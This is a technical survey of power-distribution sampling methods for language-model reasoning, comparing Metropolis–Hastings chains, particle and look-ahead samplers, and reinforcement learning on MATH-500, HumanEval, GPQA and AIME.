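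They expect this to help with reasoning because an early token can commit a solution to a poor approach. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented model adding 2 and 2. With probability 0.4, the model starts by planning and is then right 95% of the time. With probability 0.6, it starts by guessing and is then right 55% of the time. Plain sampling is therefore right 71% of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, low temperature makes the model guess in 84% of cases and raises accuracy only to 74%, while the power distribution makes it plan in 55% of cases and raises accuracy to 86%. The example assumes that the better approach leads to more probable text.

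### Drafting and revising in blocks

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, cutting a text at a random point and regenerating the rest as QUEST does. They don't start from a complete solution, because a long, poor first draft could take the chain very many steps to repair. The algorithm instead builds the text in blocks:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, which is 0.25 for $\alpha = 4$.
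2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep what comes before it, and regenerate everything up to the end of the current block at the same temperature.
3. Accept or reject the new text by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with $p^\alpha$ over texts of the current length as the target.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, return to step 1. Stop when the text is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

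The acceptance rule takes a simple form at this temperature. Let $z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha$, the sum that normalises the low-temperature probabilities at position $t$. Each regenerated token contributes a factor $p^\alpha$ to the target and $p^\alpha/z_t$ to the proposal. The powers cancel, and for a cut at position $i$,

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \prod_{t \ge i} \frac{z_t(y')}{z_t(y)}\right)$$

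The factor $z_t$ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one next token. When the model splits its probability equally between two tokens and $\alpha = 4$, $z_t$ is 1/8. The chain therefore moves towards texts in which the model puts most of its probability on a single next token at nearly every step.

The target for an unfinished text does not depend on what comes after it. With blocks of one token, the first target in the example above would favour "b", just as low temperature does. Later rounds have to undo such choices by cutting the text back far enough to resample them.

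Revision takes a lot of compute because a cut falls on average halfway through a text that keeps getting longer. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates $MT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for $M$ steps per block of $B$ tokens and a final length of $T$. At their average length of 679 tokens on MATH-500, that is 8.8 times as many. The estimate leaves out the drafts and simplifies the sum over blocks. A fuller formula from Azizi and colleagues, $1 + M(K+1)/4$ for $K$ blocks, gives about 12. For a text of 3,072 tokens, even the simpler formula gives 40, so the method suits short solutions better than the long traces of newer reasoning models.

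Karan and Du compare power sampling to one pass of reinforcement learning over a dataset of the same size, which generates about as many tokens. Unlike training, which a developer does once, power sampling requires the extra computation for every prompt.

### Results against low temperature and reinforcement learning

The comparison used two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models and the smaller, instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini. The trained versions came from running GRPO on problems from MATH only. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of attempts per problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. HumanEval is the set of programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, and GPQA here means GPQA Diamond. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges responses to 805 everyday prompts, and the score is a length-adjusted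 win rate against GPT-4-turbo.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
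| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Across the nine accuracy scores, power sampling beats plain sampling by an average of 20.7 points. Low temperature alone accounts for 14.1 of those points, with almost no extra computation. The accept-or-reject steps contribute the other 6.6, because without them the algorithm would generate every block at temperature 0.25. The paper's most striking figures, such as a gain of 51.9 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, use plain sampling as the baseline. Against low temperature, that gain is 14.7 points. On GPQA, the 1.5-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B is only three questions.

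With the Qwen models, GRPO beats power sampling by 3 to 4 points on MATH-500, which tests the subject GRPO was trained on, and by 1 to 4 points on GPQA. Power sampling leads on HumanEval. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling leads on every benchmark, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming, so the margin there partly reflects a bad training run. Later studies dispute the comparison on broader grounds.

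Power sampling did not shorten solutions, even though multiplying many probabilities below 1 penalises long texts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its solutions on MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for plain sampling and 671 for GRPO.

An exponent of 4 worked best on MATH-500, though accuracy differed little between values of 2 and above. The first two revision steps per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Going from two steps to ten added at most 3 to 4 more, and accuracy then levelled off. This plateau does not prove that the chain had reached its target distribution, and Talwar and colleagues argue that it had not.

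### Variety over several attempts

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts help less. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du found that power sampling beat GRPO in pass@k for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. Azizi and colleagues later reported similar curves for the same model. With 16 attempts, power sampling solved about 98% of the problems at least once, while GRPO levelled off near 90%.

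The contrast was weaker for programming. On HumanEval, GRPO stayed ahead of the base model up to 16 attempts. Karan and Du suggest that a narrower range of outputs does less harm when many different programs are correct. They also used a much lower exponent, 1.67, for power sampling's HumanEval curve.

Ji and colleagues measured repetition by sampling eight attempts at each of 100 MATH-500 problems. The share of duplicate answers was 83.3% for GRPO training, 62.5% for their power sampler and 58.3% for low-temperature sampling. Power sampling's answers were much more varied than GRPO's, but not more varied than those from low-temperature sampling.

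### Estimating what lies ahead

Ji and colleagues' method, Scalable Power Sampling, dispenses with the Markov chain. It rests on an exact formula for the next token under the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(y_t), \qquad \zeta(y_t) = \sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})^\alpha$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second, $\zeta$, corrects it by accounting for what can follow the token, and is large when the token leads to a few likely continuations. In the two-token example, $\zeta$ is 1 for "a" and $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$ for "b". Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by $\zeta$ gives the correct weights, 0.16 and 0.12.

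Summing over all continuations is impossible, but $\zeta$ also equals the average of $p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})^{\alpha-1}$ over continuations sampled from the base model. The program therefore takes the eight most likely candidates, samples eight continuations, called rollouts, for each, and averages this quantity over them. Cutting the rollouts short saves time but makes the estimate less accurate.

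Dividing one noisy estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias of roughly $c/m$ for $m$ rollouts and some constant $c$. The program reduces this bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical method. It recomputes the probability $m$ times, omitting a different rollout each time, then subtracts $m - 1$ times the average of these $m$ estimates from $m$ times the full estimate. The bias terms, $m \cdot c/m$ and $(m-1) \cdot c/(m-1)$, cancel, and the remaining bias shrinks like $1/m^2$. Removing this correction lowered accuracy by 4.3% on average.

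With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 70.8% on MATH-500, 75.6% on HumanEval and 34.9% on GPQA, matching or beating Karan and Du's chain on all three. It cut the time per prompt from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 in the chain's slowest case, and from 0.63 to 0.25 in the case most favourable to the chain. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the time fell from 4.1 minutes to 0.36.

Two results in the same tables favour simpler sampling methods. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote over 16 samples reached 78.9%, ahead of both Scalable Power Sampling (75.8%) and GRPO (78.5%). On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 43.0% and Scalable Power Sampling 36.4%. Power sampling added only 1 to 3 points when applied to a version of that model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if the training had done most of the sharpening.

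### Sixty-four drafts at once

Power-SMC, from Azizi and colleagues, generates 64 texts, called particles, in parallel and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The program draws each particle's next token at temperature $1/\alpha$, then multiplies the particle's weight by $z_t$, the same factor that decides acceptance in the chain. At this temperature, $z_t does not depend on which token it drew. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other way of proposing the next token based on the text so far has this property, so none gives steadier weights at each step.

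In the two-token example, 69% of the particles start with "b", which is too many. Reweighting at the second token corrects this. A particle that started with "a" has only one possible continuation and keeps its full weight, while one that started with "b" has three equally likely continuations and keeps a third of its weight. The weighted share of "a" is then $0.308/(0.308 + 0.692/3) = 0.57$, which is correct. But the correction comes one token late. In a long solution it may come hundreds of tokens late, and by then the program may have dropped the promising particles.

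To reduce this risk, Power-SMC raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the score by about 2 points. Switching off resampling lowered it by 3.6 points.

Azizi and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks, and Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of any training-free method in 13 of the 16 combinations. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings. But it uses more computation, because it generates 64 texts for each one it returns, while Metropolis–Hastings generates about a dozen. A graphics processor with spare capacity can handle the extra work, but on a busy server it leaves less capacity for other users.

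*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* combines particles with look-ahead. At intervals it generates short rollouts from each draft and uses them to decide which drafts to keep. A variant trains a small network to predict the rollouts' results.

### Cutting where the model hesitates

Other researchers kept the Markov chain but changed where it cuts the completion. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu argue that a solution contains a few real choices, such as the method of proof, followed by many tokens that carry them out. A cut at a random position usually lands among those tokens, so it changes a detail rather than one of the choices.

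They locate the choices with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 when one of two has a probability of 99%. Entropy often stays high for a while after a choice, so they look for jumps in entropy. The chance of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy there. A factor in the acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the chain's target is still the power distribution.

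To test whether the jumps mark real choices, the team regenerated MATH-500 solutions 16 times each from positions with large jumps and from positions with small ones. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. The difference is clear but modest, and regenerating from small jumps also changed many answers.

They also proved a result for an idealised tree of solutions, in which all routes are about equally likely and entropy rises only at choices. With $k$ choices per solution, their chain needs on the order of $k$ steps, while a chain with random cuts needs at least on the order of $T/b$, where $T$ is the solution's length in tokens and $b$ is the position of the first choice. For a 1,000-token solution with five choices, the first at token 10, their chain needs about 5 steps and the chain with random cuts at least about 100, up to constant factors.

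Entropy also shows which text is not worth revising. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the model is nearly certain of every token in 57% of the blocks in HumanEval solutions, so their method leaves those blocks unchanged. In the other blocks, it cuts the text slightly before an uncertain token, so that the model can reach that point through different wording, and generates five candidate endings per step instead of one.

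The newer method and Karan and Du's chain ran in the same software, so the measured speed-ups come from the algorithm alone. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version that revises only the current block ran 9.3 to 12.6 times as fast as the chain on HumanEval and 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast on MATH-500. The headline accuracies, including 42.4% on GPQA against 38.9% for the chain, come from whichever of several settings scored best on the test questions. Over eight repeated runs, only the gain on MATH-500 was statistically significant. The method also leaves out the correction for uneven cuts, so it only approximates the power distribution.

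### Faster and better-connected chains

Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, speed up the chain without changing the distribution of its outputs. A proposal depends only on the text before its cut, so if the next cut falls earlier than the current one, the program can write the next proposal before it knows whether the chain will accept the current one. PreSTO writes up to 20 possible future proposals in one batch, then makes the accept-or-reject decisions in order. Across five models and seven benchmarks, the median speed-up with Karan and Du's chain was 1.71 times. This still leaves the chain slow. On recent programming problems with Qwen3.5-9B, the chain without PreSTO took 6.5 times as long as low-temperature sampling when it ran 10 steps, and 18.4 times as long when it ran 30.

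A strongly sharpened chain can also get stuck on a plausible wrong solution. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains side by side, each with its own exponent, and let neighbours exchange texts. If the chain with the lower exponent $\alpha_1$ holds text $y_1$ and its neighbour with exponent $\alpha_2$ holds $y_2$, they swap with probability

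$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)(\log p(y_1) - \log p(y_2))}\right)$$

The swap always happens when the less sharpened chain has found the more likely text, and swapping doesn't require running the model again. The team reports a substantial improvement over a single chain. It also found a flaw in Karan and Du's code. Once a text has ended, the program regenerates it only up to its current length, so revisions can shorten a solution but never lengthen it.

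*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) instead trains a model to imitate the power distribution, which moves the extra computation from inference to training.

### The samplers side by side

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Karan and Du report 32.9% for plain sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, while Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%, which is higher than Karan and Du's result with power sampling. Zhou and colleagues ran all the main methods in one framework on five models, repeating each test 8 times, or 64 times for the AIME 2026 competition problems. The table averages their scores over the five models.

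| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 48.6 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| Low temperature | 63.9 | 64.3 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Karan and Du's chain | 67.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Particles, as in Power-SMC | 69.2 | 65.7 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Look-ahead, as in Scalable Power Sampling | 68.7 | 64.9 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Cuts at entropy jumps | 69.9 | 68.4 | 34.1 | 8.9 |

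Low temperature again accounts for most of the gain over plain sampling. Karan and Du's chain scores 3.6 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 and 2.7 points higher on HumanEval. It shows no gain on GPQA, although it had led there with every model in the original single runs. The particle and look-ahead methods do better than the chain on mathematics and worse on code. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods because no public code existed, so the originals might score higher.

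They also gave best-of-N as many tokens as their chain used, counting rejected proposals, and kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. When the samples were drawn at low temperature, the chain beat best-of-N in five of six cases, so revising one text generally made better use of the tokens than choosing among separate texts. Neither comparison includes a majority vote, which had beaten power sampling on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Ji and colleagues' table.

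## Tests of where power sampling's gains come from, 2026

Several studies in 2026 tested whether the samplers reach the power distribution and whether reinforcement learning works by sharpening, the idea that led Karan and Du to power sampling. The method raised accuracy, but that result doesn't establish either claim.

### Chains that climb and particles that collapse

Talwar and colleagues first compared Karan and Du's Markov chain over 400 steps with a hill-climber, which drops the correction for how likely the chain was to propose each text. As $\alpha$ grew, the chain accepted new text almost entirely because that text was more likely, then stayed at one likely text instead of exploring.

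Long texts often differ by 10 or more in log-probability. If the chain samples endings at temperature 1, then at $\alpha = 4$ it has a probability of $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion, of accepting a text whose log-probability is 10 lower than the current text's. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the probability is $e^{-5}$, or one in 148.

The diagnosis depends on that temperature. Karan and Du sampled endings at temperature $1/\alpha$, which leaves only the $z_t$ factors in the acceptance rule. Their chain can still behave like a hill-climber, but it climbs towards certainty about each next token, which isn't quite the same as climbing towards likely text.

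The criticism of Ji and colleagues' look-ahead method rests on an argument, not a measurement. The method averages rollout probabilities raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. If the most probable of eight rollouts has a log-probability 5 above the next, then at $\alpha = 4$ its weight is $e^{15}$, or about 3 million, times the next one's, and it almost entirely determines the average.

Starting from equal weights, Power-SMC's 64 particles fell to an effective sample size of about 8 within 64 tokens, by the next resampling check. The particles that survived to the end shared only six distinct prefixes. On one MATH-500 problem, their log-likelihoods stayed in the same narrow band whether $\alpha$ was 1.5, 2 or 4, although a sampler that tracked its target would have produced likelier text as $\alpha$ rose.

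The collapse isn't always so severe. *Sharpen Without Search*, which shares four authors with Power-SMC, reports an effective size of about 27 out of 64 on a different model. It also reports a test on a model so small that every possible text could be listed. The total variation distance between the sampler's output and the power distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) fell from 0.166 with 4 particles to 0.065 with 64. The method is therefore sound in principle, but how well it works on texts hundreds of tokens long is still an open question.

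### Simpler selection and a trained alternative

If power samplers mostly pick likely text, a simple selection rule should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested two such rules, neither of which tries to sample from the power distribution. The first draws samples at temperature 0.25 and keeps the one with the highest log-probability, either in total or averaged per token. The second generates 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial samples and copies them to get back to 16.

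They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly, using a method called Power-RLOO. For a trained model $q$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log q(y) - \alpha \log p(y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) - \log Z_\alpha$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the sum that normalises the power distribution. This sum doesn't depend on $q$, so training can ignore it. A falling loss shows that the model is approaching the target, but without $Z_\alpha$ it doesn't show how far away the model still is.

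The model always samples at temperature $1/\alpha$, so training only has to supply the look-ahead factor $\zeta$. In the earlier two-token example with $\alpha = 2$, $\zeta$ is three times as large for "a" as for "b", so training should raise the logit of "a" relative to "b" by $\tfrac12 \log 3 \approx 0.55$. For each token, RLOO compares the cost of the text that follows with the average cost in the other samples, hence the "leave-one-out" in its name. Early in training, this comparison favours tokens that lead to text the model is more certain about. Training ran for 200 steps at each of the exponents 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

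| Accuracy (%), MATH-500 / GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
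| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH-500, Power-SMC beats plain best-of-N by 3.4 points with the Qwen base model and 2.8 with Phi. Best-of-N with resampling comes within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. Selecting likely beginnings as the text is generated therefore accounts for nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on this benchmark. With the Qwen base model and Phi, selecting among finished texts gives only about half of that gain.

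On GPQA, the same rule scores below low-temperature sampling on every model. Plain best-of-N with average log-probability leads Power-SMC there by 0.3 to 0.7 points, about one question out of 198, so neither method has a real advantage.

Talwar and colleagues conclude that approximating the target more closely isn't enough to improve reasoning. The Phi results support this, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored highest on both benchmarks and led the next method by 4.5 points on GPQA. (The paper's text puts best-of-N ahead of Power-RLOO on GPQA, but its table shows the reverse.) Talwar and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps when the starting model already suits the task. The evidence for this is weak because there was one training seed and only two models finished training.

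### Why an exact sampler would return very short texts

With the Qwen base model, Power-RLOO collapsed to degenerate completions that were far too short. The target favors short completions because each token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so a long solution has a tiny probability even if every token in it is likely. A base model still writes long solutions because there are so many of them.

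The power distribution gives much less weight to a large set of individually unlikely responses. Suppose a model writes a bare answer once in a million attempts and otherwise writes one of $10^{30}$ long solutions, each with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. With $\alpha = 4$, the bare answer has a weight of $10^{-24}$. The long solutions together have a weight of $10^{30} \times 10^{-120} = 10^{-90}$, so an exact sampler would almost always return the bare answer.

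Inference-time samplers avoid this outcome largely because they rarely propose such a text. Talwar and colleagues therefore attribute the normal output lengths to the samplers' failure to converge. The two instruction-tuned models didn't collapse, probably because tuning had more firmly set the length of their responses.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, had found the same problem in April. They used reinforcement learning to maximise a text's log-probability, which corresponds to the limit of very large $\alpha$. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.5% at an early checkpoint to 19.6% at the end. When they computed the log-probability over the same fixed length for every text, so that stopping early brought no advantage, the final accuracy was 60.0%. Rewarding correct answers instead gave a stable 66.9%. In a run with a newer 4-billion-parameter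 model, accuracy fell while the likelihood reward kept rising, so the problem was the choice of reward, not a failure to optimise it.

*Sharpen Without Search* prevents the collapse by changing how it weights candidates during training. An unfinished text loses weight with every token but a finished one does not, so the method reduces the weight of each finished text by the average amount the unfinished ones lose. In a test where all candidates should have had equal weight, the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens too short without this adjustment and almost exactly right with it.

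Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 70.1% to 78.5% on MATH-500 and from 76.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, with sampling at temperature 0.25 both before and after training. At temperature 1, the MATH-500 gain is 23 points instead of 8.4, so lowering the temperature without training would have produced much of that larger gain.

This is good evidence that training towards sharper completions can work on a base model, but weaker evidence for the exact power distribution, because the length charge removes an advantage that distribution gives to short texts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the change could be measured reliably, training with a target exponent of 4 sharpened the model's token probabilities by an exponent of about 2.

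### Mild sharpening and pass@k

Talwar and colleagues also measured pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. Stronger sharpening lowered pass@k, as expected from a narrower set of outputs. At $\alpha = 1.5$, however, pass@k at large $k$ was higher than for the original model.

Both can happen with a hypothetical model that writes one correct solution with probability 0.01, one common wrong solution with probability 0.10, and 890 other wrong solutions with probability 0.001 each.

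| $\alpha$ | Chance of the correct solution | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Mild sharpening shifts probability mainly away from the scattered errors, and part of it goes to the correct solution, but strong sharpening concentrates almost all the probability on the common mistake.

Power-SMC had a poor pass@k in the same test, but the comparison was unfair to it because the team saved computation by taking Power-SMC's attempts from the particles of a single run, which share most of their text. Karan and Du had found high pass@k for power sampling.

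### The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at problems its base model could already solve occasionally, since base models catch up when both models get many attempts. The same year, He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to raise the probability of solutions the base model already ranks highly.

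*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a three-dollar test of Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts. The paper calls this result decisive, but a single pair of checkpoints is limited evidence for that claim.

Training can move probability only among texts the base model can already write and still move it differently from a power distribution, because a checker rewards correct answers whether or not they were likely. In the six-completion example, ideal training with a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the chance of the correct answer, 12, from 45% to 86%. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ lowers it to 15%. If power sampling fails to match reinforcement learning, that is therefore evidence against likelihood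 sharpening as an explanation, but not against the broader idea that training brings out existing abilities.

### Power sampling on AIME

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same 120 problems, from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025, to test several explanations of the gain from reinforcement learning. (This is not the Zhang team that studied agreement on wrong answers.) Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

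The experiments used Karan and Du's chain with $\alpha = 4$ and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6 with top-p truncation, which already sharpened the model's distribution somewhat.

| AIME accuracy (%) | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
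| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling in one case out of four, and in that case it only matched greedy decoding. Each year has just 30 problems, so a difference of three or four points means little by itself. The gap to the trained model is more consistent, at 6 to 14 points.

The chain also produced more responses with no final answer than ordinary sampling did (22.4% versus 12.2%) and more that ended in repetition (13.1% versus 6.7%). The acceptance rule probably contributes to the repetition. Once a text starts to loop, the model is nearly certain of each next token, so the factors $z_t$ are close to 1 and the chain is unlikely to accept a proposal that ends the loop.

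On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points on three base models. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling, so that model's gain didn't come from solving new problems.

### The few tokens that make the difference

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that separate the trained model from its base. Their program gives both models the same unfinished response and compares their most probable next tokens. If the tokens differ, it adds the trained model's token to the response; otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual.

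The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens in the mixed responses. Their accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). The trained model's tokens affect everything written after them. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

A single token accounted for 35% of the gain. The trained model opens its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Some of them led to a check where the base model would have stated a conclusion. In one successful response, the trained model supplied "Wait" after a sum, and a check for double counting followed. About three-quarters of the substitutions in the responses examined were ordinary changes of wording.

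A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut accuracy to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty predicted very well where the two models differed most, but restricting the Markov chain to those positions gave 9.8% accuracy, no better than ordinary sampling. Choosing the right token is harder than finding these positions, which is fairly easy.

The paper's subtitle describes these as decisions the base model "would not make", which is a little strong. The comparison uses only each model's most likely token, and the base model may well sometimes pick the other one.

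The results also complicate the use of pass@k as evidence. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues' account predicts. The mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's token choices can therefore be useful on problems that its own narrower sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new reasoning paths, because the mixture is neither of the original models and even 256 attempts can't show everything a model could write.

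*Sharpen Without Search* offers some evidence on the other side. Sharpening a Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoint already trained with GRPO raised its MATH-500 accuracy at temperature 1 from 64.0% to 73.3%, and the paper calls the two kinds of training complementary. But sharpening the original model without GRPO also gave 73.3%, and on GSM8K it gave 86.5%, against 79.4% for the combination, so GRPO added nothing to sharpening on these benchmarks. The combination did better on 60 AIME problems, with 12.9% against 10.8% for either method alone.

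### Why the results differ from those of 2025

The choice of baseline explains much of the apparent conflict. Karan and Du's largest gains were over sampling at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues used a baseline temperature of 0.6 and also reported greedy decoding, so their baselines already included part of the benefit of sharpening.

The benchmark matters too. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give an exact formula for the effect of a slightly larger exponent:

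$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(\text{correctness},\ \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

Sharpening helps only if correct responses to the same prompt tend to be more likely than wrong ones. In the six-completion example, the covariance is −0.07 at $\alpha = 1$, so accuracy falls as soon as $\alpha$ rises above 1.

Zenn and Geiping measured the correlation between a response's probability and its correctness on six benchmarks, with models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged about zero, and only MATH-500 had a positive average. The correlation tended to be stronger on prompts the model answered correctly more often, so AIME is an unfavourable case for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. They tested Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC, and no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across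 benchmarks, even with its best setting.

They kept Karan and Du's limit of 3,072 tokens, so long outputs can't be the whole explanation. Length may still have worsened the AIME results. Zhang and colleagues used the same 16 blocks and ten revisions per block over 8,192 tokens, which gave the chain one revision per 51 tokens instead of one per 19, and a much larger space to explore.

Power sampling has had mixed results on AIME. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, its original chain beat low-temperature sampling by about two points on AIME 2026. But Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on AIME 2024 and 2025 with an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. The starting model clearly matters, though these studies changed too many other things to show why.

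The reinforcement learning baselines also differed. Karan and Du trained on MATH problems, and their GRPO model's solutions on MATH-500 were only slightly longer than the base model's. During Zhang and colleagues' training, the median attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and the models learned to check their work along the way. A sampler that favours likely text has no particular tendency to write much longer solutions or to check them.

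## Sharpening answers instead of whole completions, 2026

Voting and power sampling both favour answers that are already likely under the base model, but they can favour different ones. In a vote, all three derivations of 12 count towards the same answer. Power sampling applies the exponent to each completion's probability before the probabilities for each answer are added up, which puts 12 at a disadvantage because its probability is split among three derivations.

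With an exponent of $\alpha = 2$, the six-completion example gives these weights:

| Answer | Probability under $p$ | Square each completion, then add | Add the completions, then square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 0.45 | 3 × 0.15² = 0.0675 | 0.45² = 0.2025 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30² = 0.0900 | 0.30² = 0.0900 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2 × 0.125² = 0.0313 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Total | 1 | 0.1888 | 0.3550 |

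Dividing by the totals gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0675/0.1888 = 0.358 under power sampling and 0.2025/0.3550 = 0.570 when the exponent applies to the answers. With $\alpha = 4$, these probabilities are 0.00152/0.01011 = 0.150 and 0.04101/0.05301 = 0.774.

The gap depends on how many traces share an answer's probability. If $k$ equally likely traces lead to an answer with total probability $m$, power sampling gives that answer the weight

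$$k\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{m^\alpha}{k^{\alpha-1}}$$

The divisor for 12, which has three traces, is 3 at $\alpha = 2$ and 27 at $\alpha = 4$. The divisor for 15, which has one trace, is 1 at every $\alpha$. A vote over many power samples would therefore return 15 instead of 12.

### More correct completions, worse votes

In August, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) reported in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling can raise the probability of a correct completion and still make a vote less accurate. For each problem, they tracked the total probability of correct completions and the correct answer's margin over the most probable wrong answer. In one representative setting, an exponent of 4 raised the average correct probability from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered the average margin from 0.132 to −0.072.

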